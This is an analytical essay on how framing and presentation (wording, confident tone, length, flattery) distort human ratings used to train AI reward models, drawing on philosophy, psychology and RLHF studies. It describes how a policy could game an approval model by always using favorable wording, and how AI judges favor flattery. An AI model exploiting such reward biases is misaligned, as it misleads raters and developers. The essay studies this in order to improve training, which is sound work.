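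Ishtiyaque Haji's version of the historical condition is more helpful because it makes ownership easier to apply. He asks whether people acquired their values in a way that helped them assess those values and left them free not to follow them. A child whose parents beat her into being sweet fails this test. A rater who can question and reject the guidelines may pass it, while the hypnotised rater does not. Haji's condition does not fully meet the critics' objections, though, because a clever hypnotist might implant standards that lead the rater to approve of those same standards when she examines them.

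### The reasons a rater has and the reasons there are

A reason can be a feature of the option or evidence about it, and the two do not always agree. Suppose the adviser reports that 90 of 100 patients survive, but the hospital's database is wrong and the true number is 60. A rater who gives the operation an 8 has judged well on the evidence she has, even though the operation deserves a 3 given its true survival rate. Her 8 is reason-responsive if reasons are evidence, but not if they are features of the option, because she had no way of recognising the true rate.

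An experienced nurse might feel uneasy about a recommendation and mark it down without knowing why. If her unease reliably accompanies dangerous drug combinations, her rating follows the reasons there are. But it is doubtful whether it follows the reasons she has, because she hasn't recognised the danger as a reason.

Susan Wolf's theory of responsibility uses a standard outside the person's own mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf connects free will with the ability to act in accord with "the True and the Good". If we judged ratings by an outside standard, we would reject the 8 based on the false figure, however carefully the rater had worked. This would not mean blaming her, since Wolf thinks it unreasonable to blame people who were unable to act as reason requires.

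If developers of approval models accept any rating that fits the evidence shown, a policy can raise its score by making a bad operation look good in that evidence. This is the gap Christiano described between reported and real approval. Developers could instead accept only ratings that fit the facts, but then someone has to find out the facts independently.

It makes sense to use the reasons the rater has to decide whether the frame distorted her judgement, and the reasons there are to decide whether her rating is fit for training. If she gives an 8 based on a false survival figure, framing may not have affected her rating, but the rating is still unfit for training. Correcting the figure would help, but changing the wording would not.

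### How finely to describe the process

The definition depends on what the same process would have produced in other circumstances, so we need to know what counts as the same process. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for deciding this. For the rater who gives a 2 whenever he reads about deaths, the process responds to reasons in many cases if it is "rating medical advice", but not if it is "rating medical advice that mentions deaths". If we add details until the process is "rating this exact text about this exact operation", the reasons cannot vary, so no rating could count as responding to them.

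Heering argues that theories of this kind become circular when their defenders choose the description of the mechanism that gives the answer they want. Fischer and Ravizza's own example of Brown, who is addicted to a pleasurable drug called Plezu, illustrates the problem. Brown resists the drug only when a strong reason gives him extra energy or focus, and they say that a different mechanism is operating in those cases. Michael McKenna asks why it couldn't be the same mechanism, one that reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza have to reject this description because it would contradict their claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

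Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Haji identifies the process by the desire that leads to the action, and counts two desires as the same if their underlying motives are the same. This is more definite, but developers have no good way to observe a rater's underlying motives. Carl Ginet would set mechanisms aside and ask about the agent as he actually was. Fischer worries that this brings the problem back, since we would have to say which of the agent's features to hold fixed. For example, if the word "die" alarms a rater, we would have to decide whether the alarm is part of the rater as he actually was.

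Carolina Sartorio also does without mechanisms. She says the absence of a reason can be one of an action's actual causes, so Zappa plays the banjo partly because Hendrix has not asked him to stop. Similarly, a rater may give an 8 partly because the death rate isn't high. On this view we don't have to define a process, but in practice we would still have to find out whether a high death rate would have changed the score.

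Heering's discussion of abilities suggests a more useful limit for ratings. He imagines a singer who can perform David Bowie's songs but chokes up when a former lover is present. Singing Bowie in front of the former lover is the same action in different circumstances, not a separate type of action. Likewise, rating an operation described by how many patients die is the same task as rating it described by how many survive, if the same considerations bear on both. The wording is then part of the circumstances, not the process, so nobody can explain away a framing effect by saying that the two wordings trigger different processes.

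Heering doesn't think such limits save the theory, because any process, however narrowly described, could have a still narrower blind spot. He imagines a man whose jealousy blinds him only when his partner smiles, head tilted, at someone with a moustache. This is a strong objection to a general theory of free will, but developers can use a less ambitious one. They can list the task, frames and changes in the reasons to consider, and judge a rater's responsiveness relative to that list. They have to make the list before seeing the ratings, or they could choose one that makes their data look clean. Even then, a rater who responds well under every wording on the list may have a blind spot for one that nobody thought to include.

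## Frames that carry a reason

Many psychologists who study decisions treat a framing effect as an error. If 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, then 10 die, so a rater who scores the two descriptions differently seems to have got at least one of them wrong. This verdict relies on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of an option should lead to the same judgement. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that the principle rests on two assumptions, both of which often fail. The first is that a listener can learn nothing useful from a speaker's choice of words, and the second is that a rational person can always rank the options.

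If the choice of words gives the rater information, a frame can change the rater's evidence about an option without changing the option itself. Since evidence is a reason, a rater who gives the operation an 8 in the survival wording and a 6 in the mortality wording could be responding to reasons both times.

### What a choice of words gives away

Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two frames meet only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Survival and mortality rates are logically equivalent, but doctors don't choose between them at random, so a patient may learn something from which one the doctor uses.

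In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so surprising results were common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people with a mostly white die reported how often black came up, compared with 36% of people with a mostly black die. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

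A listener can work backwards from this habit. Suppose the two sorts of die are equally common, and everyone who didn't report the black rolls reported the white ones. If the speaker mentions black, the probability that the die is mostly white is

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83+0.36} \approx 0.70$$

If the speaker mentions white, it is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. The two reports describe the same six rolls but justify different beliefs about the die. The same reasoning works whenever speakers are more likely to use a wording if some condition holds than if it doesn't.

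Listeners seem to pick up such cues without trying. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. The experimenter had asked some to put "a half-full cup" on a marked spot and others "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full, and questionnaires showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

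Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In earlier research, people playing supervisors gave a bigger budget to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie showed other participants a description of either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate, and asked them to report on it. These participants were much more likely to report the number of successes rather than failures if the team was brilliant. The supervisors were therefore responding to wording that often works as a recommendation.

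### Whether the inference causes the framing effect

These experiments show that speakers leak information and that listeners pick it up, but the framing effect might still have another cause. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the inference from the wording with three groups of students.

1. The first group read about a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and rated his value from 0 to 10. The averages were 4.93 and 3.42.
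2. The second group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player would do. Those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.
3. Everyone in the third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, along with one estimate from the second group. They rated him 5.50 on average if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

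Nobody in the third group saw a one-sided description of the player, so the inference alone produced a gap of about one point. The gap in the first group was a point and a half, but the two gaps did not differ statistically significantly.

If the inference matters, people who already know what is typical should be harder to sway. In a second experiment, 364 people rated a basketball player described as making 60% or missing 40% of his free throws, then took a quiz on professional basketball. The fitted gap in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points for those who got every question wrong and 0.56 points for those who got every question right. The same people also rated a medical treatment, and basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the gap there. This is good evidence for the leakage account, though an unplanned analysis found the pattern only among women, while men showed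 no framing effect in the basketball case regardless of what they knew.

A rater therefore has some reason to take "90 of 100 survive" as a good sign if they don't know how dangerous lung operations usually are. The account explains less in Barbara McNeil's lung cancer study, where participants had figures for both surgery and radiation and each person read about both treatments in the same wording. It is hard to see how that wording could have given them a reason to prefer one treatment over the other.

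Even a correct inference about a speaker can be poor evidence about the world. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which state that two groups are equal but imply that boys set the standard. In one experiment, 597 people read a report of equal test results with either boys or girls as the standard, then chose which group was naturally more skilled. Most participants said the sentences had influenced them. Of these, 51% chose boys when boys were the standard and 29% did when girls were. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%.

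People who did better on a separate test of spotting implied meanings were more likely to choose the group that the sentences implied was better. They may have been right about what such a speaker tends to believe, but a journalist's stereotype is weak evidence about mathematical ability, especially compared with the scores of some seven million students. This also complicates the choice of raters, because someone whose scores hardly change with the wording may have noticed an implication and rejected it, or may have missed it.

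### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

Some frames may differ in literal meaning as well as in what they suggest. David Mandel argued that people facing Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, with 600 lives at stake, read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, because more than 200 people might live in the first and no more than 200 can in the second.

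Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when its outcome was described as lives saved and 26% when it was described as deaths. With "exactly", 59% and 43% chose it, so the gap halved. But each condition had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with the precise wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a yearly class exercise. Over two years, 63% of his students chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel disputed the replication in a published reply.

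Another of Mandel's experiments found the framing effect only among people who said they read the numbers as minimums. That supports his view, but the participants sorted themselves by interpretation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. McKenzie and colleagues add that the same effect occurs in gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a stated loss as a minimum. The "at least" reading probably affects some people's choices, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

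Leaked information doesn't clearly explain it either, so the most famous framing effect is one of the harder cases for the leakage account. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So listeners could infer something about a speaker's preference from how the speaker described the certain programme. But most speakers mentioned both lives saved and deaths when describing the gamble, whereas the original problem puts both programmes in the same frame. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that speakers who use the same frame for both programmes are implicitly recommending one of them.

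### Options that a person cannot rank

Description invariance also assumes that people can rank all their options. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, trace gaps in a ranking to imprecise or conflicting values. Suppose someone cares between two and three times as much about one quality as about another. An option that scores 5 on both is better for them than one that scores 4 on the first and 6 on the second. But if the second score rises to 7.5, their values no longer determine which option is better. They might then choose different options under different wordings without ever choosing a worse one.

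A lung cancer patient may be in this position if she hasn't decided how to weigh an early risk of death against a better chance of living five years. The wording could then tip her choice without making it irrational. But the framing effect is still contamination, and an approval model has no grounds to learn it, because the wording was not a reason for either treatment.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects more boldly. He argues that hard decisions involve several values and that each frame brings out some reasons and hides others, so a rational person should be open to all of them. If no single frame covers all the reasons, that person can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even knowing it is the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail against Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess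 Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Ordinary cyclical preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are irrational because every option is worse than some other. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon avoids this because people always choose between outcomes under some description.

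Critics replied in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022. *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* objects that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On this view, Agamemnon welcomes one aspect of the sacrifice and dreads another, and has to trade them off as people do in any difficult choice. Another commentator suggested counting the frame as part of what a person chooses, which would allow for rational framing effects while keeping the rule that identical things deserve identical evaluations. Others asked whether people choose their frames rationally, since their surroundings often limit which frames are available.

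The trade-off objection seems right about Agamemnon. In any case, Bermúdez's argument would not justify the rater's scores of 8 and 6. Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind, while the rater sees one and usually doesn't know that the other would have changed the score. Bermúdez separates his cases from the classic experiments for this reason. His argument better supports showing raters several frames, in case each brings out a reason that the others hide.

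Raters who see both frames may not want to give the same answer, though. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who notice their own framing effects wish to be consistent, but they gave no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Deborah Frisch in which only 69% and 47% of the people who had shown the effect said that the two versions of the disease problem should be treated the same way. In an experiment of their own, a doctor could tell a patient that 80% of people are cured or that 20% remain sick. Just over half the participants thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Hearing arguments for and against this made no significant difference. Popular opinion doesn't determine what is rational, but a developer shouldn't assume that raters would reject every framing effect once they were aware of it.

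### Framing that nobody can avoid

Nudges are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people make better choices. Some defenders of nudges argue that since people can't avoid framing a decision, choosing the frame deliberately isn't manipulative. A surgeon, for example, has to describe the outcome of an operation somehow, and even if she gives both the survival rate and the death rate, one has to come first.

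The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, an adviser has to use some wording, but that does not entitle it to use whichever wording gets the highest rating.

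This defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't settle which wording the surgeon should use. The work on leakage suggests she should choose one that leads patients to true conclusions. "90 of 100 survive" is a fair description if 80 of 100 survive most comparable operations. If 99 do, the same words are accurate but misleading, because they imply that the operation is safer than usual.

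### Tone, length and other features of AI answers

McKenzie and colleagues hold that leaked information justifies a framing effect only if whatever leads speakers to choose a frame also justifies the listener's response to it. We can adapt this test to an AI system's answers. A feature of presentation is evidence that an answer is good if the system is more likely to produce that feature when the answer is good, and if the rater doesn't already know what the feature would tell them. Some features, such as clarity, are also merits in themselves, and a rater can credit those directly.

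A confident tone can be a reason to trust a recommendation. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time when it writes "surgery is clearly better" and 70% of the time when it writes "surgery is probably better". A rater who can't check the recommendation should trust the first wording more. But tone isn't evidence if the adviser sounds equally sure of everything, and it adds nothing for a rater who has already checked the answer.

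**Hedging.** If an adviser hedges only where the medical evidence is thin, the rater can learn from its hedges where to be careful. The hedges should lower the rater's confidence in the operation, but they may also make the answer more honest and so more deserving of approval. A disclaimer at the end of every answer gives the rater no information about any particular answer.

**Length.** If an answer is longer because it includes the five-year survival figures, the rater should credit the figures. Length itself is evidence of quality only when the rater can't judge the content and the system writes more when it knows more. Padding breaks the link between length and knowledge, and it wastes the reader's time.

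The order of treatments in a list is a reason to prefer the first one if an adviser ranked them from best to worst, but not if the list is alphabetical. When rating software shows two answers in random order, their positions can't be evidence about either answer, so any effect of position on the ratings is bias.

**Vivid detail.** Accurate details from a patient's scan suggest that the adviser has considered the scan. A moving story about one patient who went home within a week adds almost nothing to the figure of 90 in 100, and a language model can make up such a story.

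**Cited authority.** A reference to a clinical trial is evidence if the trial exists and supports the claim. A leading hospital's endorsement is evidence if it is real and the hospital knows something the rater doesn't, so it adds little for a rater who has read the trials behind it. An invented citation provides no evidence, even if it looks convincing.

**Flattery.** Telling a patient that their question is intelligent has no bearing on whether surgery is the right treatment. Praise can be evidence when the user is asking about their own work. If a trainee doctor asks whether she read a scan correctly, "you read it well" is informative, provided the system would have told her if she had read it badly.

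### When training breaks the link

In each of these cases, the feature's value as evidence depends on how the system produces it, and training on ratings can change that. Suppose human doctors use the survival wording for 83% of operations that are safer than usual and for 36% of the others, like the speakers in the die experiment. If half of all operations are safer than usual, an operation described with the survival wording has a 70% chance of being one of them. Raters who add a point for the wording are responding sensibly to evidence, and an approval model trained on their ratings learns to add the point too.

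A policy trained to score well on that model can gain the point for every operation, including dangerous ones, by always using the survival wording. The wording then gives the listener no information, so the probability stays at 50%, but the model still adds the point. The original ratings were reason-responsive, but the preference the model learned from them is now contamination. The same thing can happen with a confident tone or a long answer.

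People can adjust how they respond to a frame when they know that the speaker's interests differ from theirs. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one partner chose how to frame a quantity and the other drew a conclusion from the frame. For 16 rounds, both scored when the conclusion was right. For the next 16, the first partner scored only when the conclusion was wrong. In these competitive rounds, the first partners stopped choosing frames consistently, and the second partners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that competition between speaker and listener consistently reduced the framing effect.

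Ghasemi and colleagues also limited the speaker's freedom to choose a frame, which should make the frame less informative, but this only sometimes reduced the framing effect. If an adviser writes about deaths only because the hospital's records list deaths, raters may still infer something from the wording.

Raters of AI answers are also worse placed than the students in the game, who knew how their partners scored, because raters usually can't tell which rewards shaped an answer. Even if raters learn to discount a confident tone, an approval model fitted to their earlier ratings will keep rewarding it until developers collect new ones. If raters learn to ignore tone entirely, an adviser that sounds confident only when it has good grounds can no longer use tone to show them that it does.

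Developers can state some of this information outright. If the rating screen shows how many patients usually survive comparable operations, raters have less need to guess from the wording, like the basketball experts who already knew what a typical player could do. If a rater still gives an 8 under one wording and a 6 under the other, leaked information about the usual survival rate is no longer a good explanation for the gap.

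## How far framing moves ratings of AI outputs

The framing effects described so far come mostly from studies of medical choices, dice and basketball players. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for such effects in the kind of ratings used to train AI systems. It reanalyses two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 user requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. These are ratings of requests rather than AI outputs, but developers apply safety filters to requests too.

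Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters. (On a 100-point scale, our rater's 8 and 6 for the lung operation would be 20 points apart.) In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

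Many of the pairs differ in more than wording, and some don't differ in wording at all, so these percentages don't measure the size of the framing effect.

### Different scores for the same reply

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is a score from someone who has no view but must answer. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording might have produced a different preference. A measurement artifact comes from misunderstanding or careless reading. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled. Framing-driven approval is mainly a constructed preference.

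They applied this scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A chatbot stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
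| Measurement artifact | 4 | A chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot agrees with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The table can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected only cases with large gaps. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, a result that this question nearly guaranteed.

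The wording stayed the same in these 44 cases, so they are evidence that ratings are inconsistent, not that framing changes them. Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, since people gave their scores during conversations and the same reply can be more welcome at one moment than at another.

The 19.9% figure is even harder to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both identical prompts and identical replies. In the other 71, the rater may have preferred one reply because it was better. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold applied to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

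### Requests that differ in wording

PluriHarms comes closer to a test of framing. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for similar requests with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Only seven pairs passed their similarity threshold. One researcher judged that three pairs were the same request in different words, and that the requests in each of the other four differed in how harmful they were.

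In one of those four pairs, the first request is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. About half the raters scored the second request more than 15 points higher, as the researcher thought they should. The headline figure of 35.7% still includes those scores as inconsistent. The four unequal pairs produced 106 such cases, or 44% of the 240 inconsistencies. These raters showed reason sensitivity, which is what a developer wants from them.

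The three pairs judged equivalent are therefore the ones to look at:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

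Across the three, 70.8% of raters' scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so we don't know how far people's scores move when they see the same request twice. Without knowing that, we can't say how much of the 16.7% is due to wording, or conclude, as Ghafouri and colleagues do, that any difference on an equivalent pair must come from the wording. The PRISM greeting suggests that scores can move a long way on their own.

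It is also doubtful that the paired requests are equivalent. One app request is about how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other is for detailed steps. In the self-injury pair, the researcher decided that a stated wish to avoid the risks makes a request less harmful. By that standard, the promise not to exploit the weaknesses should also count as a reason to judge the app request less harmful.

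The study's most dramatic result comes from the reactor pair, where one rater scored one request 100 and the other 0. The first request asks how to override the boron controls by hand and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The second asks for a plan to get the most power from the reactor by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues call the two identical in substance, but a rapid rise in reactivity sounds like sabotage, while a reckless operator might want maximum power. The safeguards also differ, because an alarm only warns people and an automatic shutdown stops the reactor. A rater could reasonably score the two requests differently, but hardly by 100 points.

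Li and colleagues' method of building the dataset is another reason for caution. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set. If the two reactor requests came from the same set, the model had written them to differ in how harmful they were.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average score moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Yet only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on any pair. It is hard to see how so few people could shift the averages so much, and with 15 participants the survey adds little evidence either way.

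### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an older study of tone, offers better evidence that presentation misleads raters. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Paid raters marked the factual errors they noticed, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

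The raters missed errors generally, but missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The confident tone misled raters here, though such a tone can be evidence of accuracy.

Other raters scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This is weaker evidence because, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, good answers may sound more assertive. Their instructions to the models also changed more than tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally, so the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison.

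*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a cleaner design, in which the researchers changed only an explanation's confidence markers, such as "might" or "definitely". They assigned these at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error. Since tone was unrelated to accuracy, any extra trust in the confident version is a framing effect. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers.

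### Length, lists and flattery

Some other features sway raters less than complaints about chatbots suggest. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three votes per pair. The researchers then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

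The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (a correlation of +0.36). For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

**Lists** were the exception, because people favored them about as much as the reward models' scores did. In the human choices used to train those models, raters picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. A list can make an answer clearer, so this preference isn't necessarily contamination.

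People chose the flattering answer about half the time, showing no general preference for it. The reward models behaved similarly, but the AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. AI feedback can therefore add a bias toward flattery that human raters don't have.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of cases. These preferences may not all have been mistakes. In one example from the study, the longer answer about exercise is bloated, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and exercising for 30 minutes a day, which the shorter answer does not.

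The human votes may understate how much these features influence ordinary ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people who had passed a test for AI work and required them to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them more careful. Still, the comparison suggests that an approval model can be more biased than the people whose ratings it is meant to predict. In ordinary training data, jargon and lists occur alongside other features that raters like, so a model may learn to reward the jargon or lists themselves.

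### Reward models and the wording of the question

The question given to an approval model can also affect its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a short question. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the models' vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One question asked for the best thing ever, in one word, and another asked for the worst.

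The researchers measured how steeply each model's scores for words changed with how positive or negative the words were, according to a published list of ratings. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models' scores changed more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models individually.

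This is not a framing effect in the sense used here, because "best" and "worst" make different questions, and "love" is a good answer to only one of them. Replacing "best" with "greatest" is a fairer test of rewording, and each of the ten models gave highly correlated scores to those two versions. The study found a clearer flaw with "best", where all ten models gave higher scores to more frequent words. Some of that was because positive words are common, but after the researchers allowed for this, eight models still gave higher scores to frequent words when asked for the worst thing.

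Christian and colleagues describe research in which people chose between a holiday with striking advantages and drawbacks and a more ordinary one. People tended to pick the striking holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Cancelling one holiday means keeping the other, so the two questions should have led to opposite answers. Developers usually ask raters which response is better. If people judge AI responses as they judge holidays, asking which is worse would produce different training data.

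### Whether the effects average out

The PluriHarms results partly support the view that inconsistencies cancel out over many ratings, which a developer might take as a reason not to worry about them. More than a fifth of raters changed their rating by over 30 points between the two app requests, but some moved up and others down, and the average changed by only 1.1 points. The average for the Goldman Sachs pair did not change. Only the reactor pair showed a large shift in the average, of 14.9 points, and the two requests in that pair may not be equivalent.

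Ghafouri and colleagues reply that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. To measure consistency, they divided the variation in each rater's scores for requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. They then simulated panels of five raters deciding by majority whether each of 150 requests was harmful. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

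The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts, but that figure matches its two results added together (28 of 150). Filtering out those raters flips only 17 of the 150, or about 11%.

Whichever figure we use, the measure behind it compares a rater's scores for *different* requests on one theme, so it has little to do with framing. Li and colleagues chose requests that cover the whole range of harm. Someone who gives a mild question about self-harm a 20 and a dangerous one a 90 will therefore look inconsistent, while someone who gives both a 90 will look steady. This may partly explain why the "steady" raters gave higher scores. The difference between the two groups doesn't show that changes of wording push people's ratings in one direction.

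Averaging does not remove an influence that most raters share. Suppose a wording adds 15 points on average, and individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging 100 raters reduces the standard deviation of the result to 2 points, but the result still includes the added 15. More raters would help only if they saw different wordings, chosen without regard to the option's quality.

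So the objection is right about people's individual reactions to a phrase, as in the app pair, but not about reactions that most people share, such as the trust raters placed in assertive answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that statisticians can model the errors in more detail, with separate terms for each rater and item, but argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment. A score from someone with no opinion contains nothing to recover, while a constructed preference may contain useful information about the option under a particular wording. This seems right, although their own sorting relied so much on judgement that a developer could not yet automate it.

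### Steady raters who are wrong

A person whose ratings are unsteady may still have a preference. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be defensible.

Steady ratings do not prove that a person is judging well, either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while the developer also had emotional support in mind. Her scores will hardly change when she sees the same answers again, but they do not measure what the developer meant. A rater who only ever reads about survival rates may give the lung operation an 8 every time, and repeating the question will not reveal that he would have given it a 6 if he had read about deaths.

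Varying the frame would not catch every error, because a rater who doesn't know the subject may miss a factual error whether the answer sounds confident or cautious. An approval model trained on her scores would learn the same mistake.

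## Testing an approval by changing the reasons and the wording separately

PRISM and PluriHarms reveal little about framing because they were not designed to keep the reasons fixed while the wording changed. A developer who writes her own items can reword a recommendation without changing its merits, change its merits without rewording it, and compare how far the ratings move each time. This experiment can partly answer Fischer and Ravizza's question of what a process would have produced if the reasons had been different.

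### Building the test

Suppose raters now score the AI adviser's recommendation of the lung operation from 0 to 100. The test has six steps.

1. List the reasons before collecting any ratings. Here they include how many patients survive the operation, how many are alive after five years, how radiation compares, and whether the adviser left out anything important.
2. Write a version that changes only the frame. "90 of 100 patients survive the operation" becomes "10 of 100 patients die", and the rest of the text stays the same.
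3. Write a version that changes only a reason, for example by keeping the survival wording and cutting the number of survivors from 90 to 70.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of each edit whether it makes the recommendation better, worse or neither.
5. Collect ratings of every version, and have raters score some identical texts twice.
6. Compare how far ratings move after each kind of edit with how far they move when nothing changes.

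Write $r(x,f)$ for the score of option $x$ under frame $f$. Two averages summarise the results:

$$\text{frame sensitivity} = \text{mean of } \left|r(x,f)-r(x,f')\right|$$

$$\text{reason sensitivity} = \text{mean of } \left[r(x^+,f)-r(x^-,f)\right]$$

Here $f'$ is a second frame, and $x^+$ is a better option than $x^-$. Frame sensitivity counts score changes in either direction, because neither wording is the correct one. Reason sensitivity is signed, because a rater who scores the deadlier operation higher has responded in the wrong direction.

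Suppose a rater gives the recommendation 78 in the survival wording and 61 in the mortality wording. If the survival wording stays the same but the number of survivors per 100 patients falls from 90 to 70, the score drops only from 78 to 74. Changing the wording therefore lowers the score by 17 points, while 20 extra deaths lower it by 4. At that rate, it would take 85 extra deaths per 100 patients to lower the score as much as the change in wording does.

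These three scores leave out the more dangerous operation described in terms of deaths. Suppose the rater gives that version 40.

| | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 die | 78 | 61 |
| 30 in 100 die | 74 | 40 |

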